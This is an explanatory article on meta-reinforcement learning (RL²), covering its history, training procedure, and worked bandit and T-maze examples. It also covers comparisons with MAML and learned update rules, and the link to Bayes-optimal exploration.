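# Meta-reinforcement learning (RL²): how agents learn a reinforcement-learning algorithm in their activations

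## What does it mean for a network to learn while its weights stay fixed?

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent practises on many related tasks so that it learns new ones faster. In the version that two research groups described in 2016, the agent is a neural network with a memory. Trial and error over thousands of tasks adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections. The researchers then stop changing the weights, but the network still improves at each new task because it keeps what it learns about the task in its memory. One group called the method RL², and the other called it deep meta-reinforcement learning.

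The simplest task that shows the effect is the two-armed bandit. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability the agent does not know, and 0 otherwise. The agent has 100 pulls to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose the left arm gives a reward 30 per cent of the time and the right arm 80 per cent. Pulling at random would then collect about 55, and always pulling right about 80. A trained agent with frozen weights, which no longer change, might pull left and get 0, pull right and get 1, try each arm a few more times, and then pull right almost every time. If the left arm is better on the next bandit, the agent starts over and settles on left.

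In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network on 20,000 bandits, with each arm's reward probability picked at random between 0 and 1. They then set the learning rate (the size of the weight changes) to zero and gave the network 300 new bandits. It still found the better arms. When they removed the input that carried the last reward, performance was at chance, as expected, because a network with fixed weights can't learn which arms are better without seeing the rewards.

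Whether this counts as learning depends on the definition. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) uses computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition, under which an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience. This doesn't require the weights to change, so the bandit player qualifies. So does a hand-written program that keeps a tally of wins for each arm and favours the arm with the better record. The program's code stays fixed while its tallies change. In the trained network, the weights correspond to the code, though they were produced by training rather than written by a programmer. The activations, which are the momentary signal levels of the network's units, correspond to the tallies.

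### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward, a number that measures how well the agent did without any indication of what it ought to have done. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL2*, the other founding paper, describe a task in the field's standard way, as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of:

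- a set of states and a set of actions;
- the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state;
- a reward *r* for each action in each state;
- a distribution of starting states, a time limit *T*, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent's aim is a policy π that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards,

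η(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the sum runs from 0 to *T*. A bandit is about the smallest MDP there is, with several actions and nothing that needs the name of a state.

If the policy is a neural network with weights θ, a policy gradient method improves it by small changes to θ. The agent acts, collects rewards, and the method then makes each action more likely or less likely according to the reward that followed. In its plainest form the direction of change is

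∇η = E[ Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ],

where Gₜ is the discounted reward from step t onwards. Both 2016 papers trained their networks with refinements of this idea. It is a slow way to learn, because a single reward is a noisy signal and each step has to be small.

Many tasks are partially observable, meaning that the agent sees only part of the state, as a card player sees only one hand. Playing well then depends on what the agent remembers. A randomly drawn bandit is also partially observable, because the agent never sees the payout probabilities that determine which arm is best. It has to estimate them from a limited number of pulls. Each pull used to learn about an arm (exploration) could have gone to the arm that looks best so far (exploitation). If the agent stays with whichever arm pays first, it will sometimes be stuck with the 30 per cent arm, but if it keeps sampling both, it will miss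 out on a good part of what it could have won.

Memory comes from recurrence. A recurrent network feeds its own activations back to itself, so that its state at step t depends on its state one step earlier:

h(t) = f( h(t−1), x(t); θ ).

Here x(t) is the new input, θ the weights, and h the hidden state, the activations the network carries from one step to the next. In Wang and colleagues' bandit experiment, x(t) contained the last action, the last reward and the number of steps so far, and the recurrent part of the network had 48 units. The state of those units held all the network's information about the current bandit, as opposed to bandits in general.

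RL² therefore involves two learning procedures that run at different speeds. The outer algorithm, the policy gradient method, adjusts θ gradually over thousands of tasks drawn from a task distribution (a set of tasks with a probability for each). The inner algorithm is whatever procedure the trained network carries out on h within a single task. People choose the outer algorithm, but the inner one results from training and need not resemble it.

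### How a learning rule can sit in fixed weights

Evidence that learning itself can improve with practice first came from animals. Harry Harlow reported in 1949 that monkeys with long practice at finding food under one of two objects needed only a single try with a new pair to choose correctly from then on. In machine learning, Schmidhuber (1987), in *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, argued that a system should treat every problem as at least two problems, solving it and improving its own strategies for solving it, and that it should not stop at this first level of self-improvement. The work was a student thesis with few results, and Schmidhuber judged the computers of the day too weak for the kind of self-reference he envisaged.

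In the early 1990s, Schmidhuber described a concrete design in *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix*. He gave every connection in a recurrent network an address and added output units that let the network read and change any of its own weights, including those that controlled the reading and changing. He presented this as a thought experiment and acknowledged that it required heavy computation at every step and that its error surface had many local minima, where training gets stuck short of a good solution. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a less ambitious approach in *Learning a synaptic learning rule*. They wrote the rule for changing a connection as a function with adjustable parameters, used the same function in many neurons, and searched for good parameters with genetic algorithms or with gradient descent, which changes parameters in small steps that reduce the error.

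In both designs, learning still meant changing weights. Cotter and Conwell (1990), in *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, had already proved that this is unnecessary. They showed that, for most of the networks and learning algorithms then in use, a recurrent network with fixed weights can approximate the behaviour of the network whose weights change. They concluded that a system may show learning without changing its synapses.

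*Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001) uses a single connection to explain how a network with fixed weights can learn. An ordinary connection multiplies its input x by a weight w, and a learning rule computes the new w from the old w, the input, the output and the error. This rule is a function, so a neural network can approximate it. A small recurrent network can therefore replace the rule, with the current value of w circulating inside it as a signal. A unit that multiplies x by the circulating w then replaces the original connection. The output is the same as before, but w is now an activation, so all the real connections, including those inside the small network, can keep their weights fixed.

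Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999), in *Fixed-weight on-line learning*, designed four networks of this kind. Two had backpropagation, the usual method for computing how much each weight contributed to an error, built into their fixed weights. The other two used a rule that also followed the gradient but needed less computation. All four could learn functions from discrete and from continuous families. Most of their weights tolerated some disturbance, but the recurrent connections that held the stored information had to be accurate to within 0.5 per cent, because errors there compound. If a loop returns 99.5 per cent of its signal on each pass, the signal, and so the "weight" it stores, shrinks by about two fifths after a hundred passes.

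This work showed that fixed weights can hold a learning algorithm, but it had not yet produced a new one, because the designers had built in rules they already knew. Meanwhile, the wider field had acquired a name and a collection of its work, *Learning to Learn*, which Thrun and Pratt (1998) introduced. Wang and colleagues take their definition of meta-learning from Thrun and Pratt. A system meta-learns if it improves faster in each new task, on average, than it did in past ones.

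### Training a network to become a learner

In *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent*, Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell (2001) gave up hand-wiring the network. They reasoned that any recurrent network can count as a learning machine, though a very poor one if its weights are random. Because its errors vary smoothly with its weights, gradient descent should be able to make it a better learner. Earlier researchers had mostly tried genetic algorithms, which need too many evaluations once a network has thousands of weights.

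The method depends almost entirely on how the data are arranged. Each training sequence uses one function, which the experimenters pick at random from a family, such as all quadratic functions of two variables with coefficients between −1 and 1. At step j the network receives an input x(j) and must produce the function's value y(j). It also receives y(j−1), the correct value for the previous input. The experimenters reset the network's memory at the end of each sequence, and the next sequence uses another function.

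The one-step delay prevents the network from copying y(j) to its output, which it could do without learning anything if y(j) arrived together with x(j). Because the next question is different, the previous answer is useful only as evidence about which function the network is dealing with. To use that evidence, the network has to remember the previous question and combine the pair with what it had gathered before. Since each sequence has a new function, the weights can store only what all the functions have in common and a procedure for working out the rest. Every wrong answer counts, including those at the start of a sequence, so training favours procedures that identify the function quickly. When the experimenters used longer sequences, with more examples per function, the early errors weighed less and the resulting learners were slower and more exact.

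Most recurrent networks failed at it. On a family of 14 simple logical functions, one standard network had a mean squared error of 0.21 in tests, while a constant guess of one half would have scored 0.25. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network with memory cells, reached 0.038. Hochreiter and colleagues had expected this difference on theoretical grounds. All the examples in a sequence are equally informative about the function, so the third should affect the final state as strongly as the ninetieth. In an ordinary recurrent network, a signal tends to shrink or grow with each step. An LSTM cell passes its content on to itself at full strength, and gates control what gets in. The hand-built networks of 1999 had needed the same precision in their storage loop.

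The hardest family was the quadratics, with six unknown coefficients. An LSTM network with 5,373 weights learned to pick up a new quadratic function in about 35 examples. Its mean squared error on test sequences was 0.00068 for outputs between 0.2 and 0.8, including the large errors at the start of each sequence. Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no iterative learning algorithm with comparable performance. The learner that gradient descent had found was still not the fastest possible, because six exact examples are generally enough to solve for the six coefficients directly with algebra.

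In one experiment, learning a function meant little more than recognising which of the training functions was in use. Younger and colleagues examined the memory cells of a network trained on all 16 logical functions of two arguments, and found that four units held a binary code for the current function. The tests could not have included a new function, so the network only had to identify one of the 16. By contrast, a network trained on functions with three continuous parameters kept three continuous values in its cells, and it could not have found the right values for a new function in a finite list of training functions. The network that learned quadratic functions also produced a signal that fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps since the sequence began. Many hand-designed learning procedures shrink their step size on a similar schedule, though this network was not explicitly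 trained to do so. Younger and colleagues believed that the signal gave early errors more influence, but they did not prove that the network used it this way.

There is no sharp boundary between recognition and learning here. A network already trained on the family of tasks learns faster than one that starts from nothing because it only has to find six numbers.

### From correct answers to rewards

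The two 2016 papers applied this arrangement to reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues present their method as an extension of the 2001 work. Duan and colleagues instead group the 2001 paper with methods in which a meta-learner explicitly updates a separate model, whereas in RL² one network both learns and acts. The 2001 paper does not fit that description, since its recurrent network also served as both learner and model, and Hochreiter and colleagues remark in a footnote that one cannot in general separate the stored model from the stored learning algorithm. The two 2016 set-ups are so alike that the name RL² can serve for both.

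The earlier network received the correct answer to the previous question, while the new one receives its own previous action and the resulting reward. The outer algorithm also changes, from gradient descent on known errors to a policy gradient method that uses the same rewards, so neither the network nor the outer algorithm ever receives the correct action.

The inner algorithm now has a harder problem to solve. After a wrong answer, the 2001 network was given the correct one, whereas a bandit player that pulls the left arm and gets 0 learns a little about that arm and nothing about the right one. The network's outputs in the earlier experiments also had no effect on which examples it received, but the bandit player's choices determine its data. If it never pulls the right arm, it cannot infer what reward that arm gives. Learning from existing information is therefore not enough, and Duan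 and colleagues stress that the agent must also learn to explore, a problem that hardly comes up in supervised learning, where the correct answers are given.

No term in the objective pays for curiosity as such. What makes exploration worth learning is that the outer algorithm maximises reward over the whole of the agent's time with a task. A pull on the unfamiliar arm may cost something on average. If it reveals a better arm with 90 pulls to go, it repays the cost many times over, while on the last pull it can repay nothing. An agent that explores early and stops in time collects more than one that does not, and policy gradient training strengthens whatever collects more. (The procedure has further details, and there is a theory of what the ideal balance would be; both need more room than a bandit with two arms.)

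Wang and colleagues describe the result as a second reinforcement-learning algorithm inside the first, which may work quite differently. The outer algorithm changes the policy in tiny steps over thousands of tasks. The inner one can switch from one arm to the other after a few pulls, because h can change a lot within a task and is reset when the task ends. It can also use regularities that a general-purpose method would ignore. If one arm is good exactly when the other is bad in every training task, a pull on either arm gives information about both, and the network can learn to use it that way. Being fitted to the training tasks becomes a disadvantage if the tasks change.

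### Two other ways of learning to learn

RL² differs from other meta-learning methods by learning a new task in the network's activations rather than in its weights.

The best known is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, count MAML as the first landmark among gradient-based meta-learners and RL² as the first among memory-based ones. What MAML learns is a set of starting weights φ. For a new task i with loss Lᵢ, the system takes one or a few ordinary gradient steps from there:

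θᵢ = φ − α ∇Lᵢ(φ),

where α is the step size. Training then adjusts φ so as to make Lᵢ(θᵢ), the loss after the step, as low as possible on average over the tasks. The starting weights need not be good at any task as they stand. They need to be a place from which a short walk leads to good weights for each.

On a bandit, a MAML agent would pull arms for a while under its starting policy, compute a gradient from the rewards, update its weights, and continue with the new ones. Until the first update, its choices would not depend on what it had seen, unless it also had a memory. An RL² agent can respond after every pull. However, MAML's inner algorithm is known to be gradient descent from a learned starting point, and it remains gradient descent even on a task unlike those in training. RL² gives no similar assurance on unfamiliar tasks, because its inner algorithm is whatever training happened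 to produce.

The update rule itself can also be learned, as Bengio and colleagues proposed around 1990. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Oh and colleagues did this for reinforcement learning on a large scale. They used one neural network, the meta-network, as the reinforcement-learning algorithm. It determined how a population of other networks, the agents, changed their weights while learning to play Atari video games. The researchers repeatedly estimated how a small change in the meta-network would affect the agents' learning and adjusted it accordingly. The resulting rule outperformed several human-designed algorithms, in some cases on tasks not used in its training, and it improved with more training environments and computing power.

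Here, as in RL², training produces the learning algorithm. But the algorithm sits in one network and changes the weights of another, so researchers can detach it and use it to train a new agent for as long as they like, with the results accumulating in that agent's weights. An RL² agent's inner algorithm can't be detached in this way, because it is part of the same weights that recognise the inputs and choose the actions. Its results are held only in the hidden state, so resetting that state erases everything the agent learned about the last bandit.

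## How is an RL² agent trained?

RL² uses a standard outer algorithm. The method differs in the order in which tasks arrive, what the network receives as input, and when the network's memory resets.

Duan and colleagues divide training into trials. A trial is a series of n episodes on one task, and an episode is a single run from a starting state to the end. The program draws a new task for every trial and a new starting state for every episode:

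```
choose initial weights θ
repeat until performance stops improving:
    for each trial in a batch:
        draw a task M from the distribution p(M)
        h ← h₀                              (reset the memory)
        a, r, d ← placeholder, 0, 0
        for episode = 1 to n:
            s ← a starting state of M
            repeat until d = 1:
                h ← f(s, a, r, d, h; θ)     (update the memory)
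                draw action a from π(· | h; θ)
                carry out a in M; receive r, d and the next s
    change θ to raise the reward of whole trials
```

At each step the network receives the current state s, its last action a, the reward r that followed, and a termination flag d, which is 1 if the last step ended an episode and 0 otherwise. The flag helps the network distinguish a reset to the start from an effect of its own action. If the task is partially observable, the network receives an observation instead of s.

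The hidden state h carries over from one episode to the next and resets to h₀ only when a new task begins. Duan and colleagues also tried networks that reset part of the hidden state after every episode, but found no improvement. The arrangement is still in use. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes the same trial structure and calls a recurrent policy the default way to carry memory through a trial.

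The two founding papers use "trial" and "episode" in opposite senses. Duan and colleagues call 100 pulls on one bandit a trial of 100 episodes, since each pull is a complete run of a one-step task, while Wang and colleagues call them an episode of 100 trials. So when Wang and colleagues reset the memory at the start of each episode, they reset it at each new task, as Duan and colleagues do. Anyone who read "episode" in Duan and colleagues' sense would wipe the memory after every pull, and the agent could learn nothing. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) uses "trial" as Duan and colleagues do, with "lifetime" as a synonym.

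### The objective

The outer algorithm adjusts θ to maximise

J(θ) = E_{M ∼ p(M)} [ E_{τ ∼ p(τ | M, θ)} [ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ] ].

The outer expectation averages over tasks M. The inner one averages over trajectories τ, the sequences of states, actions and rewards that can arise when a network with weights θ acts in M. Unlike the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective, this one averages over tasks, and its sum runs through all n episodes without resetting t to zero when an episode ends. According to the documentation of garage, a software library that includes the method, the original code of Duan and colleagues implemented this sum by joining the episodes of a trial into one long episode before computing any returns.

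Wang and colleagues built a bandit that shows why the range of the sum matters. One of its ten ordinary arms gives a reward of 5 and the others give 1, and the position of the best arm changes from task to task. An eleventh arm gives between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identifies the best arm (0.2 means arm 2). The agent has five pulls. If only the next pull counted, it should avoid the eleventh arm, which gives 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for a random ordinary arm. Over five pulls, starting with the eleventh arm gives an average total of 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55. Trying the ordinary arms in turn until the best one appears, then staying with it, gives an average of 11. Their agent, trained on the reward of all five pulls, learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then stay with the best arm.

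The discount factor γ also affects how much exploration is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues set it to 0.8 for this task, which reduces the two totals to about 12.4 and 6.8 and leaves the eleventh arm well ahead. At 0.1 the order would reverse (about 1.1 against 1.6), and an agent that maximised the objective would not pull the informative arm. Even at 0.99, the value Duan and colleagues used, the last reward has less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first in their longest bandit tasks, which had 500 pulls.

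RL² counts reward from the first step of a trial. Beck and colleagues describe a more general objective that ignores reward from the first K episodes, with RL² as the case where K = 0. A positive K suits a robot that can practise before its performance matters. The agent can take larger risks in those first K episodes because poor results there don't count against it. In RL², each exploratory step has to lead to enough extra reward later in the trial to make up for any reward lost by exploring.

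### Why the policy must depend on history

Nothing in the objective mentions memory, and an agent could in principle ignore its past. Take the earlier bandit with one 30 per cent arm and one 80 per cent arm, and suppose that the better arm is on the left in half of the tasks and on the right in the other half. A policy that ignores its history pulls left with some fixed probability p. Its expected reward per pull is

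½[0.8p + 0.3(1 − p)] + ½[0.3p + 0.8(1 − p)] = 0.55,

whatever the value of p. Weight changes that only shift the preference between left and right therefore gain nothing on average. To get from 0.55 towards 0.8, the choice has to depend on what earlier pulls paid. If the better arm were always on the left, the agent could simply set p to 1, and the answer would sit in the weights. A variety of tasks is not enough by itself, either. As Duan and colleagues point out, the tasks must call for different strategies.

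An RL² agent must also find out which task it faces, because it receives no description of the task. In multi-task reinforcement learning, the agent receives that description along with its observations, so it can act correctly from the first step. Beck and colleagues treat the whole RL² trial as one partially observable problem. Its true state is the pair (M, sₜ), where the task M stays the same throughout the trial, and the agent observes only (sₜ, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁). The best policy generally depends on the whole history, or on a summary that keeps everything relevant to the future. For a bandit whose arms give a reward of 1 or 0, the number of wins and losses on each arm is enough, so the agent can forget their order.

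The agent's memory is reset before each new task for the same reason. The analysis in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) assumes a fixed initial memory state, h₀. If h₀ is the same for every task, it can't reveal which task has begun, so the agent has to start from what is true of the tasks in general.

### One trial, step by step

A small T-shaped maze shows what the hidden state has to do. The agent starts at the foot, walks to the junction and turns left or right. One side holds a prize worth 1, and the other is empty. The prize's side is chosen at random for each trial and stays the same for the trial's two episodes. Suppose the prize is on the right and the agent happens to try the left first.

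| Step | Input (place, last action, last reward, flag) | What the hidden state must retain | Action and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | foot, placeholder, 0, 0 | nothing yet | forward |
| 2 | junction, forward, 0, 0 | nothing about the prize | left; no prize, episode ends |
| 3 | foot, left, 0, 1 | the left side is empty | forward |
| 4 | junction, forward, 0, 0 | the left side is empty | right; prize |

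The inputs at steps 2 and 4 are identical, but the agent should turn left at one and right at the other, so its choice has to depend on the hidden state. The evidence arrives at step 3, when the agent is back at the foot and can't use it yet, so the network has to store it until the agent reaches the junction. An agent that does this guesses in the first episode and turns correctly in the second, collecting 1.5 prizes per trial on average, compared with 1 for an agent that guesses in both.

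Early in training, the agent guesses both times, and the trial in the table is a lucky one. A policy gradient method with a baseline compares the total reward after each action, up to the end of the trial, with the baseline's prediction. Leaving discounting aside, the agent could expect 0.5 at step 4 and received 1, so the update makes turning right more likely. If it had gone left again, it would have received 0, and the update would have made turning left less likely. At step 2, it could expect 1 from the rest of the trial and received 1, so its first turn stays as likely as before.

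At step 4, the update raises the probability of turning right given the current hidden state. In other trials the prize is on the left, and the agent gets credit for turning left after finding the right side empty. Over many trials, any general preference for one side cancels out, as it did in the bandit, and the link between "left was empty" and "turn right" remains.

The gradient also reaches the weights that formed the memory. The network computed its hidden state at step 4 from its hidden state at step 3, which it had computed from the information that the left side was empty. Backpropagation through time, which is backpropagation applied along the steps of a recurrent network, follows this chain in reverse. It adjusts the weights so that the hidden state records an empty left side more clearly. The agent thus learns both what to store and how to use it from the same reward.

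### The two 2016 implementations

Both groups followed this scheme, with different networks and different outer algorithms.

| | Duan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | GRU with 256 units | LSTM with 48 units in the bandit tasks |
| Inputs besides the observation | last action, last reward, termination flag | last action, last reward and, in most tasks, the step number |
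| Outer algorithm | trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) | advantage actor-critic |
| Baseline | a separate GRU, except in the maze task | a second output of the same network |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.8 in two bandit experiments, tuned in the others |
| Memory reset | at each new task | at each new task |

Like an LSTM, a GRU (gated recurrent unit) uses gates to control what its memory keeps. TRPO limits how far a single update can change the policy's action probabilities. Advantage actor-critic trains a policy (the actor) together with an estimate of the reward still to come (the critic), which serves as the baseline.

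The baseline needs its own memory because much of the credit for exploration comes from changes in its predictions. In their bandit experiments, Duan and colleagues used a setting that gives little direct weight to rewards more than a few steps after an action. A pull that reveals a good arm can still get credit immediately, even if it produces no reward itself. If the baseline has access to the result, it will predict more reward for the rest of the trial, and that increase counts in the pull's favour. A baseline without access to the history couldn't raise its prediction in response to the result.

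Whether the policy and the baseline should share a network is less clear. Duan and colleagues found that sharing made training more stable in their maze task and improved the final result. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, found that sharing made the gradients larger and hindered learning. They tested algorithms that reuse old experience, unlike the 2016 algorithms, so both findings may be right. Ni and colleagues also found that almost no two earlier implementations made the same design choices. With careful choices, their own recurrent agents outperformed more specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments.

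To keep the agent from settling on one action too early, Wang and colleagues also trained it with an entropy bonus, which is larger when the action probabilities are more evenly spread. In the bandit experiments, they reduced the bonus's weight from 1 to 0 during training. An untrained agent has no reason to pull the eleventh arm and does so only by chance, so the randomness the bonus encourages supplies the first examples of useful exploration. Once the weight reaches 0, training favors exploration only when it increases reward.

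### Which ingredients are essential?

Wang and colleagues name three ingredients: a recurrent network trained by deep reinforcement learning, a series of related tasks, and an input that contains the last action and reward. Some of these can take other forms.

The agent needs a memory, but it doesn't have to be recurrent. Beck and colleagues note that any policy that depends on the history would work, and later researchers have used transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Training doesn't strictly require reinforcement learning either. Ortega and colleagues describe a variant in which the network learns to predict the actions of experts who know the current task, while the network has to infer it. RL² is attractive because it needs only rewards, whereas this variant needs an expert for every training task.

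The training tasks must call for different strategies, but they must also share some structure so that practice on one helps the agent learn the next.

The reward input gives the agent evidence about the task, but this evidence can also come in other forms. A bandit player can't learn without the reward input. According to Ortega and colleagues, though, the reward needs a separate input only if the agent can't work it out from its actions and observations. For example, an agent that could see the prize in the T-maze would not also need to receive the number 1. The last action is an input because the network outputs only probabilities, and a random draw outside the network then picks the action. Without this input, a bandit player couldn't tell which arm produced the reward.

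Once the weights are frozen, the outer algorithm no longer uses the reward, which is then just one more observation for the network.

These conditions are common enough that researchers can create them by accident. Wang and colleagues cite a navigation study by Mirowski and colleagues, also from 2016, that was not presented as meta-learning. Mirowski and colleagues trained LSTM agents, with past rewards and actions as inputs, in a maze where the goal moved between tasks. A trained agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory did not improve in this way. Wang and colleagues consider it "almost certain" that studies of this kind involve the same effect.

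Matthew Botvinick's group at DeepMind, which wrote the Wang paper, reportedly also discovered the effect this way. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, Botvinick recalled in an interview that the researchers noticed a meta-learning algorithm in a recurrent network without having tried to design one. They later saw the effect with other kinds of memory too. In a follow-up paper on the brain, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) call a similar set of conditions sufficient for meta-learning.

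The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied under the post that this was "extremely basic RL theory". If an agent can't see everything it needs, its best policy depends on what it has observed, and in a bandit that means exploring first and then exploiting. Shah did not dispute that the agent learns in its activations, but he didn't think this should surprise anyone. The calculation with the two mirrored bandits supports him. It also suggests that "sufficient" is too strong, because the conditions make a learner useful but do not ensure that training finds one. In a task with pairs of unfamiliar images, fewer than half of Wang and colleagues' training runs reached the best possible performance, even with their better network.

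Ortega and colleagues argue that meta-learning can arise even if nobody divides the data into tasks or resets the memory. They consider a system that learns to predict a single endless stream of data. If its memory has a finite number of states, it must return to at least one of them repeatedly. Each return is like the start of a new trial, because the memory is the same as before but the source of the data may be in a different condition, which acts as the hidden task. Training on a long enough stretch of the stream therefore amounts to training on many tasks. The designer has not chosen these tasks and can't easily control what the system learns to learn, which Ortega and colleagues list as an open problem in AI safety.

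## What learning algorithm should the training produce in theory?

An ideal inner algorithm would account for how common each kind of task is, learn from every step, and explore exactly as much as the remaining time justifies. Such an algorithm is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other algorithm has a higher expected reward on tasks drawn from the same distribution. The idea is decades older than RL². In 2019, Ortega and colleagues argued that meta-learning with memory optimizes for this algorithm, whether or not its designers intend this.

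### Turning an unknown task into a known problem

In an RL² trial, seen as one partially observable problem, the task M is the hidden part of the state. The agent can still assign a probability to each task it might be facing. These probabilities are its belief state b. At the start of a trial, b is simply the task distribution p(M). When action a in state s leads to reward r and next state s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

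b′(M) = b(M) P(s′, r | s, a, M) / Σ_N b(N) P(s′, r | s, a, N).

The numerator multiplies each task's old probability by the chance of this outcome under that task. The denominator sums over all possible tasks N so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The agent's choice of action is not evidence about M, because the agent made it without knowing M.

In the earlier example of two mirrored bandits, one arm wins 80 per cent of the time and the other wins 30 per cent. A win on the left raises the probability that left is better from 50 per cent to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 73 per cent. If the next pull on the left loses, the probability drops to about 43 per cent. The loss outweighs the win because losses are 3.5 times as common on the worse arm, while wins are only 2.7 times as common on the better one.

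The agent knows both s and b, and the next pair (s′, b′) depends only on the present pair and the action. The pairs are therefore the states of a new, larger MDP with nothing hidden in it. Researchers call it a Bayes-adaptive MDP. With k steps left in the trial, the highest expected reward from a pair is

V_k(s, b) = max_a [ r_b(s, a) + γ Σ P_b(s′, r | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′, b′) ],  V₀ = 0,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes (s′, r), and r_b and P_b are the expected reward and the outcome probabilities, averaged over tasks with the weights b. A policy that picks the maximising action at every step is Bayes-optimal.

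The equation needs no separate exploration term because its last factor contains b′, the belief after the outcome, and so already accounts for what the agent will learn and how it will use it. A common shortcut, which *EUBRL* (2025) describes, is to hold the belief fixed while planning and update it only after acting. Duff and Barto explain in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* that if a good option looks bad at first, an agent that plans this way may never collect the evidence that would correct its mistake.

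Control engineers studied this problem long before machine-learning researchers trained recurrent networks on it. Feldbaum (1960) introduced dual control in *Dual control theory. I* and derived the general form of the optimal algorithm in *Dual control theory. II*. The control is "dual" because every action must both investigate the environment and direct it (Santamaría and Ram, *A New Heuristic Approach for Dual Control*). A controller that acts too soon relies on poor information, while one that is too cautious gathers information for so long that it fails at the task.

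By 1959, Bellman and Kalaba had studied decision-making of this kind in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*. Duff and Barto credit them with treating the physical state and the information about it as a single state, which Duff and Barto call a hyperstate. In their view, this resolved the conflict between exploration and exploitation "in principle". In practice, the number of hyperstates to examine grows exponentially with the number of steps.

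In *Optimal learning*, a thesis on ways around this obstacle, Duff (2002) calls the search for the best learning strategy "a sort of meta-problem", in which strategies are judged over a distribution of environments the agent is likely to meet. The RL² objective uses the same standard. One of Duff's methods also resembles RL² in outline, since it uses gradients to improve policies that have a small, finite memory.

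### A worked example with two pulls

Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and arm B gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.55. The agent has two pulls, with no discounting. A's average reward is 0.5, so B looks better.

On the last pull, only the immediate payoff matters. If A has won once, its expected payoff is 2/3, and the agent should pull it again. If A has lost, its expected payoff is 1/3, and the agent should switch to B. Starting with A is therefore worth

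0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 ≈ 1.108.

Pulling B twice gives an expected total reward of 1.10. Pulling A first lowers the expected reward on the first pull by 0.05 but raises it on the second by about 0.058, because the agent then knows more about A. Pulling B first and A second gives only 1.05, because the agent has no pulls left to use what it learns about A.

If B's expected reward is q instead of 0.55, starting with A gives an expected total of 5/6 + q/2, and pulling B twice gives 2q. The two are equal at q = 5/9, or about 0.556, and above that pulling B twice is better. This threshold rises with the number of pulls left, from 0.5 with one pull to 13/22, about 0.591, with three. Discounting lowers it. With two pulls, a discount factor of 0.8 and B back at 0.55, pulling B twice is slightly better than starting with A (0.990 against 0.987).

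Even the best policy collects less on average than an agent that knew A's probability from the start, which would pull the better arm both times and collect 1.30. The difference, here about 0.19, is the regret. Hoppmann and Scholz illustrate this with a racing driver who loses time early on by braking a few times to find out how slippery the track is. The informed agent's average doesn't depend on what the learner does, so a policy that maximises expected reward also minimises expected regret, as Duan and colleagues point out for the RL² objective.

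### What the agent needs to remember

A bandit player needs only the number of wins and losses on each arm. If an arm's probability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then after w wins and l losses its expected payoff is

(w + 1) / (w + l + 2),

which gives the 2/3 and 1/3 above. The two counts are a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that keeps everything relevant to the decisions still to come.

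Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that predicts tosses of a biased coin. Its states are counts of heads and tails, so "heads, tails" leads to the same state as "tails, heads". Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences but only 11 states. For a bandit with two arms and 100 pulls, the counts can take about 177,000 values by the end, and a computer can solve the value equation for all of them. With five arms, there are more than four trillion. An MDP with several states is harder still, because the agent needs separate counts for every action in every state.

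Which summary is sufficient depends on the task distribution. In the mirrored bandits, the agent only needs to track the probability that left is better. In Wang and colleagues' bandit with the informative eleventh arm, it only needs to remember which arm the eleventh one identified.

### Why RL² training aims at the same solution

RL² training never solves the value equation. It adjusts the network to raise the average reward over N sampled trials,

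J(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ Rᵢ,

where Rᵢ is the discounted reward of trial i. Ortega and colleagues observe that this average is a Monte Carlo estimate, which is an estimate from random samples, of the expected reward under the task distribution. Bayes-optimal behaviour is by definition the behaviour that maximises this expected reward. If training finds the network that maximises it, and the network can represent any policy that depends on the history, the result must be Bayes-optimal.

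No one computes a belief state at any point, but the probabilities come in through the sampling of trials. In 1,000 trials with the mirrored bandits where the network always pulls left first, left is the better arm in about 500, and the first pull wins in about 400 of these. It also wins in about 150 of the other 500. The network has received the same inputs in all 550 winning trials, so it has to respond in the same way. Left is the better arm in 400 of the 550, or 73 per cent, which is the figure that Bayes' rule gave.

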